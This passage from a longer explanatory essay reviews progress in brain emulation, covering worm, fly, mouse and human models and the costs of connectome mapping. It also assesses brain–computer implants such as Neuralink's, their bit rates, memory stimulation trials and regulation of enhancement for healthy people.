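| Human | 86 billion | Less than a millionth of the brain | Tiny samples, in patients | Signals from brain scans |

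### The worm

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long. John White and colleagues published its wiring diagram in 1986, after fifteen years of work. They traced the neurons by hand on printed micrographs with coloured pens, because their computer had 64 kilobytes of memory and couldn't handle the job.

Forty years later, the main shortage is recordings of neural activity. The wiring diagram leaves out details such as the strength of each connection, which modellers usually have to find by watching the neurons in a living animal. Biologists breed worms whose neurons make a protein that glows when the cell is active, then film them under a microscope. The best films cover about half the neurons for a few minutes.

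Schons estimates that recordings of freely moving worms capture less than a third of their neurons, and he attributes this to the movement. The worm's head is 50 micrometres wide and swings by nearly twice that distance every second, and its body bends into circles and omega shapes that no current software can follow. However, Zanichelli and colleagues describe films of about 60 moving worms that captured around 150 neurons in the head, or half the worm's total, at fewer than two frames per second. A worm held still is easier to film, but it can't show most of the behaviour a model should explain.

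Critics often ask how anyone could emulate the 86 billion neurons in a human brain when nobody can emulate the worm's 302. Schons answers that small animals can be harder to record than larger ones, which is true of a worm that keeps moving. But wiring alone also doesn't reliably show how signals travel through the worm's nervous system. In 2023, Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and watched how the others responded. Across the 23,433 pairs they measured, signals often took different routes from those expected from the wiring. Neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they have no synapse with. The worm makes more than 300 neuropeptides, one class of these chemicals, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that includes them. Mammals use neuropeptides too, but the worm depends on such signals unusually heavily, so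 wiring may be a better guide to the human brain than to the worm's.

The most complete worm model is BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024. It has 136 neurons, each divided into compartments less than two micrometres long, with 14 types of ion channel (the pores that carry electrical current in and out of a cell). The team checked five of the neurons against electrical recordings from real ones and used those five to set the properties of the rest. They then adjusted the synapses until the neurons' activity rose and fell together as it does in films of real worms. The neurons drive 96 muscles in a simulated body, and the body's movement changes what the neurons sense. The model zigzags towards a chemical much as a real worm does, but without its synapses it no longer moves forward properly.

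BAAIWorm reproduces one behaviour with fewer than half of a real worm's neurons. A real worm also sleeps, searches for food, and learns to approach smells it has met while eating. The model's synapse strengths also may not match the worm's, because they were fitted to an overall pattern of activity that many different sets of strengths could produce.

Another group, Simeon and colleagues, trained neural networks on films of 284 worms without modelling the biology. The networks can predict a worm's neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Their error shrinks steadily as the amount of data grows, and if that trend continues, predicting about two minutes would take some 8,400 worms. At 16 minutes per worm, that is roughly 2,200 hours of filming. Several laboratories could manage this together, though the result would still be a simulation rather than an emulation.

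### A fly brain that responds to sugar

The fruit fly is a better test of how much wiring alone can do. In 2024, a large collaboration published a map of a female fly's brain with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. That year, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, built a working model of 127,400 of those neurons (*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, 2024).

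Their neurons are about as simple as a model neuron can be. Each has a voltage that leaks back towards a resting level. When one neuron fires, the voltage of each neuron it connects to changes by

s × n × W,

where n is the number of synapses between the two neurons on the map, s is +1 or −1 depending on whether the first neuron excites or inhibits others, and W is a constant. If the second neuron's voltage reaches a threshold, it fires too and resets. W is the same for every synapse in the brain, and it was the only number the team could adjust. The rest came from the map, from earlier experiments, or from software that predicts which chemical each neuron releases.

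A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the tube's largest segment. When the team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons 100 times per second, MN9 fired in every run. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only one of 100 runs, so the response depended on the specific wiring.

The team also tested the model against living flies, bred so that light would activate a single type of neuron, and covered 106 types from the feeding region. The model predicted that 11 types would make MN9 fire, and activating 10 of them did make the flies lift the proboscis. So did four of the 95 types it predicted would do nothing. The model was therefore right for 95% of the types, but always predicting "nothing" would have been right for 87%, because only 14 types had any effect. Finding 10 of those 14 with only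 one false positive is more impressive.

Some of the errors have likely explanations. Every neuron in the model is silent until something stimulates it, whereas many real neurons fire all the time. Inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect, so the model missed a cell type that seems to work by inhibiting another inhibitor. It also missed one that appears to depend on neuropeptides, which the model leaves out.

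This is a remarkable result for a model with one adjustable number, and the best evidence so far that a wiring map contains much of what an emulation needs. But the response to sugar is a short reflex from the tongue to a muscle that requires no memory, and the team could test it with most of the brain inactive.

### The fly in the video

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, and eats. Its chief executive, Andregg, called the fly "a real uploaded animal" with 91% "behavior accuracy" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026). Two days later the company published a much more careful technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (Eon Systems, 2026). The fly combines the Berkeley model, whose lead developer now works at Eon, with a published model of the fly's visual system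 and a published simulation of its body. The brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds.

| In the video | What the wiring supplied | What people added |
|---|---|---|
| Eating | The path from taste neurons to MN9 | How strongly food stimulates the taste neurons, and how MN9's firing moves the proboscis |
| Grooming | The path from touch neurons in the antennae to neurons that trigger grooming | Virtual dust, and a controller that moves the legs |
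| Steering and speed | Activity in a few of the neurons that carry commands from brain to body | The conversion of that activity into turns and forward speed |
| Stepping | Nothing | Controllers trained to imitate the walk of real flies |
| Vision | Part of the structure of a separate model, which other researchers trained on a visual task | The link to the main brain model, which so far has little effect on behaviour |

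A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands out of the brain, and Eon uses a handful. The company compares this to predicting where a car will go from its steering wheel and pedals, without simulating the engine. That is a reasonable way to build a demonstration, but most of what viewers see on the screen is body movement whose details don't come from the simulated brain.

Andregg doesn't say what the 91% measures. It matches the 10 correct predictions out of 11 in the Berkeley experiment. If it comes from there, it measures how well the model predicts a single movement of the proboscis, not walking, grooming or finding food.

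The Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, objected strongly in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. It argues that a body already able to walk and balance will turn almost any signal into something that looks like behaviour. The arena was also so simple that it may have allowed only one sensible action at each moment. The foundation would judge an emulation by whether its neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, including when the fly is doing nothing in particular.

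Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) at the University of Washington demonstrated the problem in *The digital sphinx* by connecting a simulated fly's body to a model of the worm's brain. They linked 148 sensors in the fly to the model's 302 neurons at random, then trained an artificial network to turn the output of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's six legs. The fly walked realistically. Worms have no legs, so the worm's wiring can't have contained any instructions for walking, and the trained network must have learned them all. The journal's reviewers found the evidence for this basic point solid but asked for more analysis.

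The Washington experiment shows that realistic walking is no evidence of a realistic brain. It doesn't show that Eon's fly works in the same way, because Eon chose many of the links between brain and body by hand. Srinivas Turaga, who models fly brains at the Janelia research campus, says in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network connected to the same body in this way might also produce a walking fly. Eon could test this by shuffling the wiring, as the Berkeley team did, and checking whether the fly still grooms and eats, but its technical account reports no such test. Philip Shiu, the company's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that the fly is "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it an embodied model.

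### Maps that continue below the neck

The female brain map ended at the neck, so Eon couldn't trace the neurons that move the legs. Newer maps include the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025) describes a male fly's entire central nervous system, with 166,691 neurons of 11,691 types. The journal Cell published the paper in September 2026, after a decade of collaboration between Janelia and Google. Januszewski and Jain (2026) report in *A connectomics milestone* that the map has 125 million connections and is the largest brain map so far by number of neurons.

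A map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord appeared in Nature that June. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* reports that the map suggests local circuits control much of the fly's behaviour and coordinate with one another. If so, a model that steers a body through a few command neurons leaves out a large part of how a fly moves. Modellers can now try to replace the trained walking controllers with the fly's own circuits. To do that, they have to match thousands of sensory and motor neurons to the right sensors and muscles, and Brunton and colleagues say much of that work remains.

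### Making a mouse map affordable

The largest detailed map of mouse brain tissue is still the one published in 2025, which covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex containing about 120,000 neurons. Researchers had recorded activity in the same tissue while the mouse was alive, which makes the map far more useful for modelling. People have so far corrected the reconstructions of only a small fraction of the neurons.

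Correcting mistakes in traced neurons used to be by far the largest cost. The tracing software can break one neuron into several pieces or join pieces of different neurons into one. A person needs 20 to 30 minutes to correct a fly neuron and can need 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is much larger and has more branches. The Wellcome Trust's 2023 report estimated that a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million to image and another $7–21 billion to correct. Schons now estimates the total at about $100 million, or $1.40 per neuron, because of the three advances behind his five-year schedule.

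PATHFINDER, the Google system that cuts the correction work about eightyfold, identifies which pieces belong to the same neuron. It learned how real neurons branch and curve by training on thousands that people had already checked. When two pieces might belong together, it scores how natural their combined shape looks and rejects implausible combinations.

Expansion microscopy replaces the electron microscope with an ordinary light microscope. A light microscope can't separate points less than about 200 nanometres apart, and the finest parts of a neuron are ten or twenty times smaller than that. Technicians soak the fixed tissue in the ingredients of a gel similar to the absorbent material in nappies, attach the tissue's molecules to the gel, and add water. If the gel swells twentyfold in every direction, two points 10 nanometres apart end up 200 nanometres apart, and a light microscope can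 separate them. The volume grows 8,000-fold, so a mouse brain of half a cubic centimetre would fill about four litres.

The colour-coding comes from protein barcodes. The non-profit E11 Bio gets each neuron to make its own random combination of marker proteins, which antibodies then stain in different colours. Twenty markers, each present or absent, give about a million combinations. Software can match two pieces of a neuron by colour even if there is a gap between them. Neurons have to make the proteins while they are alive, so a person who wanted a barcoded scan would need the treatment before death.

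The $100 million estimate depends on all three advances working together. Dividing Wellcome's correction costs by 80 still leaves $90–260 million, before imaging costs. To reach $100 million, barcodes or better software would have to remove most of the remaining human work, and the light microscopes would have to be much cheaper to run than electron microscopes. Elsewhere in the same essay, Schons puts the cost of a first mouse map in the low hundreds of millions, which seems safer. Nobody has yet combined the methods at full scale. Expansion microscopy has reached a resolution of about 20 nanometres in small samples and has imaged whole mouse brains quickly, but not both at once. The US National Institutes of Health began a programme in 2023 to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. Even at the higher estimate, a mouse map would cost at most a twentieth of what people expected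 three years ago.

Simulations of the mouse brain are already far larger than the maps of its wiring. *Supercomputer Builds Most Detailed Mouse Cortex Simulation*, from Neuroscience News, reports that a team used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a whole mouse cortex with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Nobody has mapped a whole mouse cortex, so most of those synapses must follow statistical rules about which kinds of cell tend to connect. The simulation therefore resembles a typical mouse cortex rather than that of a particular mouse.

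### Eighty-six billion guessed neurons

The largest piece of human brain mapped in detail is about a cubic millimetre of cortex and contains around 16,000 neurons. When Zanichelli and colleagues wrote their survey, people had fully corrected the reconstructions of 104 of those neurons.

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai nevertheless simulated a whole human brain. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022, published in a journal in 2024) describes their model, which has 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses and ran on 14,012 graphics processors. It was 65 times slower than a real brain when its neurons fired about 7 times per second and 119 times slower at 30 times per second. At the higher firing rate, five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours to simulate. The processors spent much of that time waiting for messages from one another. Placing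 neurons that communicate heavily on the same processor cut the heaviest traffic between processors by up to half.

The team based the wiring on MRI scans of one researcher's brain. MRI shows roughly how strongly regions connect, but it can't distinguish the thousands of neurons within a cubic millimetre, so the team had to guess which neurons connect to which. In *Simulating the whole brain as an alternative way to achieve AGI*, one of the researchers writes that the roughly 100 trillion connection parameters "were estimated". The model also has about 560 synapses per neuron, which is five to ten times too few according to Schons.

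The team fitted the model to functional MRI, which measures changes in blood flow rather than the firing of single neurons. An enormous number of wirings would produce the same scan, and the differences between them probably include everything the researcher remembers. The model is therefore a simulation under the definition used here. It showed, however, that existing computers can store and run a network of simple neurons as large as a human brain. With a real wiring map, the same computers could have run something much closer to an emulation, but they would still have needed the right values for every neuron and synapse.

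### Working out what a neuron does from how it looks

Recordings could in principle supply those numbers, but the best methods record about a million mouse neurons 20 times per second, or 20 million measurements per second. Schons calculates that recording a whole mouse brain at the speed neurons fire would take 14 billion measurements per second, and a human brain 17 trillion. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want researchers to predict how each neuron behaves from its shape, connections and the molecules it contains.

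To learn how to make such predictions, researchers need animals in which they have measured both structure and activity. The larval zebrafish is the best candidate, because it is transparent and has only about 100,000 neurons. A team from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one fish while it responded to its surroundings, then sliced and scanned the same brain. The work took hundreds of attempts and cost more than $10 million. Januszewski and Jain report that Google has publicly released a preliminary version of the combined data.

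Even a nearly complete recording of a brain's activity may not show which neurons drive which. If two neurons always fire together, one may be driving the other, or a third may be driving both. Researchers can tell these cases apart by switching neurons on and off with light, as Randi and colleagues did in the worm. They can do this in fish and flies, but not throughout a human brain.

The evidence so far is mixed. The Berkeley fly model predicted a reflex from only the wiring and a rough idea of each neuron's chemistry, but signals in the worm often did not follow its wiring. Mammals may fall somewhere in between. The Allen Institute also expects a human emulation to require predictions of this kind, however powerful computers become.

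### How a brain changes

If researchers solved that problem and could read the strength of every synapse from a scan, they would know the brain's state at the moment of death. To run the brain for more than a few moments, they would also need the rules by which that state changes. Andregg concedes that Eon's fly has no such rules and can't form long-term memories, as real flies can. Male flies remember being rejected by a female, and some flies prefer to turn left or right for days at a time.

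A scan can't show a synapse changing, because the chemicals that preserve the tissue also stop all activity in it. Researchers can watch a living synapse grow or shrink over several days under a microscope, but they can see only a few of its molecules.

The usual way around this is to compare one group of synapses fixed before learning with another fixed afterwards. That takes a lot of synapses, because they differ so much to begin with. Even in worms of the same age, 40 to 50% of the connections can vary from one animal to the next. Imagine a type of synapse whose strength typically varies by 50% around the average, and a lesson that strengthens it by 5%. With n synapses in each group, the uncertainty in the difference between the two averages is

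50% × √(2/n).

To reduce this to 2.5%, half the size of the change, each group needs 800 synapses. Those measurements would give only the average change under one set of conditions, but an update rule has to give the change for any timing of the signals, any starting strength and any level of chemicals such as dopamine. Testing ten values of each would mean 1,000 combinations and up to 1.6 million measurements for one type of synapse. Good theories would reduce the number of measurements, because researchers could test a few likely rules instead of measuring every combination.

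A study of the elephantnose fish shows how a wiring map can help explain the workings of a brain circuit. The fish senses its surroundings with electric fields, but its own electric pulses interfere with that sense. A circuit in its brain learns to predict and cancel the interference. Biologists already knew from decades of experiments on living tissue that some cells in this circuit learn quickly and others slowly, but not why it needed both. In September 2026, a team led from Columbia University published a wiring map of the circuit in Nature. The map showed that fast cells are always paired with slow ones, according to the Zuckerman Institute's *Electric Fish Keep From Blinding Themselves With These Brain Cells*. The fast cells adapt quickly but also react to random noise, and the slow cells keep the prediction stable.

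Januszewski and Jain, whose group at Google helped make the map, call the result the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far. The map showed how known update rules work together, but the rules themselves came from recordings of a circuit that biologists had studied for decades because its job is unusually clear. Most parts of the human brain have no such history of study, and nobody is sure what many of them do.

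### Results that would change the dates

A fly emulation that learns would be the most informative result in the next few years. Researchers could give the emulation and a group of real flies the same training, then compare their behaviour and neural activity a day later. If simple neurons and a few update rules were enough, a human emulation might run on computers that already exist, and the earlier forecasts would look much more likely. If the emulation worked only after researchers had added hundreds of kinds of molecule, both the scanning and the computing for a human brain would become far harder. An emulated fly that only walked and ate would be much less informative, even if it looked convincing on video. Schons's forecast for the fly implies an emulation that learns, because he counts changes in wiring among the things an emulation must include.

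Reading a memory from a dead brain would be even more relevant to uploading. A laboratory could teach some flies to avoid one smell and others to avoid another, scan all their brains, and ask a second team to work out from the scans which fly had learned what. Success would show that a scan can preserve something an individual has learned, at least in a fly. If the second team kept failing despite good scans, the methods might be missing whatever stores memories, and the brains people are preserving now might lack it too.

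For mammals, the most useful test would be to take a method that predicts neural activity from structure in fish and try it on the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, where recorded activity is already available to check the predictions. If it worked there, researchers would no longer need to record activity from a whole mammalian brain, which may be physically impossible. If such methods kept failing, a complete map of the mouse brain could be finished on schedule without leading to a working emulation.

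If researchers measured a worm completely and still couldn't emulate it, that would be the worst result for optimists about brain emulation. For now, missing data may be the reason they can't, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, calls data the main barrier for the whole field. In 2023, Haspel and colleagues proposed to collect the missing worm data by stimulating every neuron and measuring how the others respond. They expected this to take thousands of hours of experiments, but two years later they had not published a budget.

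## What brain implants can do for a healthy mind

A brain–computer interface leaves the living brain to do its own thinking, so engineers can build a useful one without solving the problems that delay emulation. More than 30 people have taken part in Neuralink's trials, and several can move a cursor at least as fast as most people move a mouse. But the trials recruit people who have lost abilities. *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication* reviews 15 studies of implants in the cortex, covering 29 cases, and none of the patients had functional movement in their arms or legs. A merger with machines would need a device that helps someone who can already type and speak.

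### From spikes to text

When a neuron fires, the voltage around it changes very slightly, and an electrode within about a tenth of a millimetre can detect the change. Neuralink's N1 implant has 1,024 electrodes on flexible threads. A surgeon sets the implant into the skull, and a robot inserts the threads into the brain, as Silverman explains in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*.

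The implant detects spikes at each electrode, and a program called a decoder works out what movement the user intends. A simple decoder for a cursor is

v = W × r + b,

where r is the list of recent spike counts, v is the cursor's velocity, and W and b are numbers that the program learns. During calibration, the user imagines following a moving target while the program finds the values that best predict the target's motion. Newer decoders use neural networks, but they also learn by matching brain activity to known intentions.

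Electrodes shift slightly and pick up different neurons, so a decoder gets worse over time. According to *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей* (Jin, 2026), Neuralink has trained a model on data from more than 50,000 hours of implant use to correct for this. Its decoders can now work for weeks instead of days, and some users have cut calibration from 10 minutes a day to 10 minutes a week.

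*Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026) describes a trial in which two people with paralysis produced text by trying to press the keys of an ordinary keyboard. A decoder converted each attempted finger movement into a letter, and a language model then corrected the sentence based on how likely each word was to follow the previous four. The faster user reached 22 words per minute with 1.6% of words wrong, an error rate that Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) compares to that of able-bodied typists.

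Speech implants record activity in the part of the motor cortex that controls the lips, tongue and voice. In Neuralink's first published result, one participant reached 75 words per minute with 5.8% of words wrong in their first week (IT之家, *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破*, 2026). The company hasn't said whether the participant was repeating set sentences or talking freely.

Much more evidence about daily use comes from a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the neurons controlling movement. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) followed him at home for almost 23 months. According to NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026), he used his speech implant for more than 3,800 hours and rated 79% of about 180,000 sentences as correct or mostly correct.

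An implant can also write to the brain by passing small currents through electrodes, which makes nearby neurons fire. Neuralink plans to do this for blind people with a second product, Blindsight, which turns a camera's images into pulses and sends them to the visual cortex. The user should see spots of light called phosphenes. Musk said on 3 December 2026 that the first human operation was imminent, according to *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon* (zhangguanghua, 2026).

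Writing to the brain is much cruder than reading from it. A pulse makes a whole group of neurons fire together, whereas in normal vision each neuron has its own timing. The typing and speech implants only read. Their users see or hear the computer's response like anyone else, so the implants speed up only communication from the user to the computer.

### Who has one, and how long it lasts

| Device | Electrodes | Where they sit | People |
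|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink N1 | 1,024 | In the cortex | More than 30 |
| Precision Neuroscience's film | 1,024 | On the surface of the cortex | Five in its first full study |
| Paradromics Connexus | 421 | In the cortex | Speed figures come from sheep |
| Synchron Stentrode | 16 | In a blood vessel beside the cortex | 10 by November 2025 |
| Neuracle NEO | 8 | On the membrane covering the brain | On sale in China |

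China has more implanted patients than any one Western company. About 120 people there have had a device for over a month and still have it, according to 科技区角's *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人* (2026). In March 2026 the country's regulator approved the Neuracle system, the first implanted brain–computer interface to go on sale anywhere. It lets people with spinal injuries grasp objects by controlling an air-powered glove. By November, doctors had written 12 commercial prescriptions for the system.

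The number of electrodes can be misleading, because many stop working or never pick up a neuron. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports that only 10–15% were working in Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh. He could still use the device well with those roughly 100 to 150 electrodes.

Nobody has yet had a Neuralink implant for three years. Some older research implants have worked for more than five years, which is a good result for a patient who has no other way to speak. A healthy 30-year-old would have to accept repeated brain surgery unless the device lasted half a century.

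### How many bits a person needs

Musk argues for a link on the assumption that people are limited by how fast they exchange information with computers. We can test this assumption with bit rates.

Neuralink's record for cursor control is 11.32 bits per second, equivalent to choosing correctly among 1,024 equally likely squares on a screen a little more than once a second. Able-bodied people score 8 to 10 with a mouse, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). In 2017, the best patient in a Stanford trial scored 3.7, so the record has tripled in nine years. Musk predicted in 2024 that Neuralink would beat the record by orders of magnitude in the coming years.

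Paradromics' *Think Fast* estimates that transcribed speech carries about 40 bits per second. At 140 words per minute, the conversational speed Neuralink is aiming for, that is about 17 bits per word. Multiplying words per second by 17 gives a rough bit rate for other ways of exchanging text.

| Channel | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing implant in the 2026 trial | 22 | 6 |
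| Neuralink, imagined typing | 40 | 11 |
| Neuralink, attempted speech | 75 | 21 |
| Ordinary speech | 140 | 40 |
| Silent reading | About 240 | 69 |

A healthy person dictating to a computer is almost twice as fast as the best implant in the table. The implants' rates also somewhat overstate how much information the brain sends, because the language model supplies some of it. For example, if a chatbot wrote a whole email from one decoded word, the words per minute would be very high, but the brain would have sent only 17 bits.

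Paradromics has measured an information rate of over 200 bits per second, five times that of speech, from implants in the auditory cortex of sheep. Its engineers played sequences of tones to the sheep, and software tried to identify the tones from the sheep's brain activity. The experiment shows that the hardware can carry that much information out of a brain. But the information came from sounds the sheep heard, whereas a human user would have to produce that much information intentionally.

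There is good reason to doubt that anyone can. The Caltech biologists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister compared typists, video-game players and memory champions, and estimated that people express information through their behaviour at about 10 bits per second. Their figure for speech is lower than Paradromics' because they allow for how predictable language is. They conclude that a brain implant would carry no more of a healthy person's thought than a telephone does.

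Ordinary writing also suggests that output speed is rarely the problem. A novelist who produces 1,000 words in a five-hour day averages about three words per minute, a seventh of the typing implant's speed, because most of the day is spent deciding what to write.

A defender of Musk could reply that words are a poor way to convey thoughts. Someone can picture a face in a moment and then spend ten minutes describing it badly. An implant that read the picture directly would save most of that time, which would be useful to a designer or a police witness. But conveying thoughts more easily wouldn't by itself give people better ones.

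Faster input would also run into the brain's own limits, since the eyes already deliver far more information than anyone can attend to. Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, expresses a related limit as an inequality:

I_flow ≤ Φ_H.

Here I_flow is the information that brain and machine must exchange during a decision, and Φ_H is the brain's own processing capacity. The machine's share of the work can grow without limit, but the person can genuinely consent to only a limited part of a decision. The inequality is an assumption of a model with no data behind it, but it expresses the worry raised earlier about who would be deciding in Kurzweil's merged minds.

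Bandwidth is clearly the main limit for a paralysed person who can't speak, but not for most healthy people, so Musk's argument works only if a link does more than carry messages faster.

### A million connections

A link that changed thinking itself would need far more connections than today's implants have. Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* suggests a million, though this is a rough guess. The first patient in the BrainGate trials had about 100 electrodes in 2004, and Neuralink's first patient had 1,024 twenty years later, so the number doubled about every six years. At that pace, the ten more doublings needed to reach a million would take until about 2084. The number would have to double every year to reach a million by 2034, early enough for the brain–cloud links that Kurzweil expects in the 2030s.

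Another obstacle is that electrodes kill neurons, though the number killed may not be the main problem. If each connection killed ten neurons, a million connections would kill 10 million, or about 0.06% of the 16 billion in the cortex. Ordinary ageing kills about that many in four months. But the neurons killed by an implant would all be close to the electrodes, in the tissue the implant was supposed to help. Each insertion also risks damaging a blood vessel.

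Benson-Tilsen's objection about software, that no programmer knows what to send back to the brain, is more fundamental. Engineers can decode movement because they can see whether the cursor went where the user wanted, but nobody can specify the correct output for half of an original philosophical thought.

The usual reply is that programmers don't need to know, because brains learn to use new inputs. Cochlear implants are the best example. They replace thousands of sensory cells in the inner ear with about 20 electrodes. The result sounds harsh and strange at first, but many adults who have lost their hearing learn to follow conversation within months.

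However, people born deaf who get the implant as adults usually benefit much less, probably because their auditory cortex never learned to process speech in childhood. A reasoning aid would be new to every adult brain. Cochlear implant users also get constant feedback, since each misheard word soon causes confusion, while someone learning to use a reasoning aid might wait weeks to find out whether an idea was any good.

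Benson-Tilsen's own solution is to connect brain tissue to other brain tissue and let the neurons learn the code. White matter, the long-distance wiring between brain regions, makes up about half of a human brain but only a tenth of a rodent's, which suggests that long-range communication matters a great deal for intelligence. Electronic links between distant regions could carry signals faster than nerve fibres and take up less space. But synapses also send signals backwards, which may be important for learning, and an electrode would not pass these on.

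Two people could be linked in the same way. Benson-Tilsen thinks this might need a hundred times fewer connections, or about 10,000, which makes it worth trying soon. But he isn't sure that two linked people would be much better at philosophy than two people talking.

### Memory trials

Attempts to stimulate memory with implants come closer to enhancement than typing with them does. The volunteers are usually epilepsy patients whose surgeons have already implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures.

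Simple stimulation can make memory worse. In a 2016 study of 49 patients, Joshua Jacobs and colleagues reported this effect from stimulating the hippocampus, which is essential for forming new memories, or the neighbouring entorhinal cortex.

Later teams did better by responding to what the brain was doing at the time. Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues (2018) trained a program to recognise brain activity that usually led to forgetting, and stimulated the temporal cortex only at those moments. Recall improved by about 15% across 25 patients. The same year, Robert Hampson and colleagues modelled how the hippocampus fired when a patient remembered a picture correctly. They then stimulated it in the predicted pattern while patients in a small group looked at new pictures, and scores rose by about a third.

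Hampson's method partly overcomes the objection about code, because the engineers copied a pattern that the brain had already used successfully. But copying may also limit the gain, since it could make a person's best moments more frequent without making them better. Many people with epilepsy have poor memories, so some of the improvement may be restored function. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the experiment in healthy people, who have no medical reason to have electrodes implanted in their hippocampus. Remembering pictures and word lists is also very different from reasoning.

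### Getting in without threads

Many healthy people would refuse an operation that pushes threads into the cortex, and several companies are trying to make surgery less invasive. Precision Neuroscience (2025) can slide a thin film of electrodes onto the brain's surface through a narrow slit in the skull. Its first five patients were already having brain surgery for other reasons. Synchron threads its device, the Stentrode, through a blood vessel, which avoids opening the skull but makes data transfer much slower. Paradromics, a competitor, calculates that the Stentrode transmits only one or two bits per second.

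Neuralink still uses threads, but in May 2026 a surgical team in Toronto put them through the dura, the tough membrane around the brain, without cutting it open. The company says this will make the operation safer and faster, according to Road to VR's *Elon Musk’s Brain-chip Startup Aims for Scalability with New Transdural Procedure*.

Subsense, the startup that Kurzweil advises, wants to avoid surgery altogether. Its nanoparticles would travel from the nose to the brain, and magnetic coils in a cap would then control them to stimulate neurons and read their activity. The company has raised $27 million and plans to sell to patients before consumers. Oreskovic saw only a non-working mock-up of the cap. Even if the particles reach the brain safely, the cap, several centimetres away, will have to distinguish between the signals of neighbouring particles.

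Ghost Mail's *The next space race is all in our heads* put the fundraising target of Merge Labs, Altman's company, at $250 million, nine times what Subsense has raised. Merge plans to connect with neurons using molecules instead of electrodes, and to carry the signals with ultrasound. Ultrasound reaches deep into the brain, but existing methods detect changes in blood flow, which lag behind neural activity by a second or more. Merge's molecules would have to make the neural activity itself detectable by ultrasound.

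Living neurons may be the most interesting alternative, because they could overcome two of Benson-Tilsen's objections. Science Corporation, founded by former Neuralink staff in 2021, grows neurons in a device and places it on the brain's surface, where the cells extend fibres into the tissue. The device doesn't have to penetrate the cortex, and each neuron can form thousands of synapses. But a neuron sends the same signal through all its synapses, so a thousand grafted neurons would provide only a thousand channels, even if they formed a million synapses.

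Neuralink received a US patent on the same idea in November 2026. The patent covers an interface made of transplanted neurons, which light would activate and a camera or electrodes would read. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) notes that the inventors include Max Hodak and Alan Mardinly, two of Science Corporation's founders.

### From patients to buyers

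In the United States, a company normally begins with a small trial to check that an implant is reasonably safe. It then runs a larger "pivotal" trial and asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell the device for a particular condition. The FDA allowed Neuralink to begin its pivotal trial in November 2026, nearly three years after Arbaugh's operation. The company says people with ALS may be eligible, but has not said how many it will recruit or when the trial will end.

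Once regulators approve a device for one condition, American doctors may use it for other purposes, though the manufacturer can't advertise them. A healthy person could therefore find a willing surgeon before any company has permission to sell implants for enhancement. With today's implants, brain surgery would let that person control a cursor, which they can already do by hand.

To sell brain implants openly to healthy people, a company would have to show that the benefit justified the risk even with no illness to treat. Regulators sometimes accept surgery on healthy people, as with breast implants, but they can change their minds. The FDA took silicone breast implants off the market for most cosmetic use in 1992 because of safety doubts and didn't allow them back until 2006.

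Bublitz, Chandler and colleagues (2025), in *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech*, propose a pre-emptive ban on non-medical implants until researchers properly understand their effects on the mind. They also propose a compulsory "Mental Impact Assessment". The assessment would be hard to pass for a device meant to change how people think, because its intended effect and its possible harm are both changes to the mind. The European Institute of Bioethics, in its *Recommendations to the European Commission on Brain-Computer Interfaces*, favours risk-based rules and wants policymakers to separate what companies hope to build from what their devices can do now.

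Newsday points out that the computer mouse and text-to-speech software first served people with disabilities, and expects neurotechnology to spread the same way. Healthy customers can already get some of the benefits of an implant without surgery. Meta's wristband, for example, lets them control other devices by reading electrical signals from their muscles. A wristband maker can improve its product every year, while a company developing an implant that writes signals into the brain to aid reasoning would have to begin with a small safety trial. If that trial started in 2030 and the company then moved as fast as Neuralink has, the pivotal trial would begin around 2033.

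## What enhancement would cost, and who could afford it

A working implant or upload would lead to widespread enhancement only if most people could pay for it or have someone else pay. Prices vary widely by method. Some parents already buy embryo selection for less than the price of a car, while running one emulated mind on rented computers would cost about $40,000 an hour. Uploading would also require money to develop the method and scan each person.

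### Developing the method

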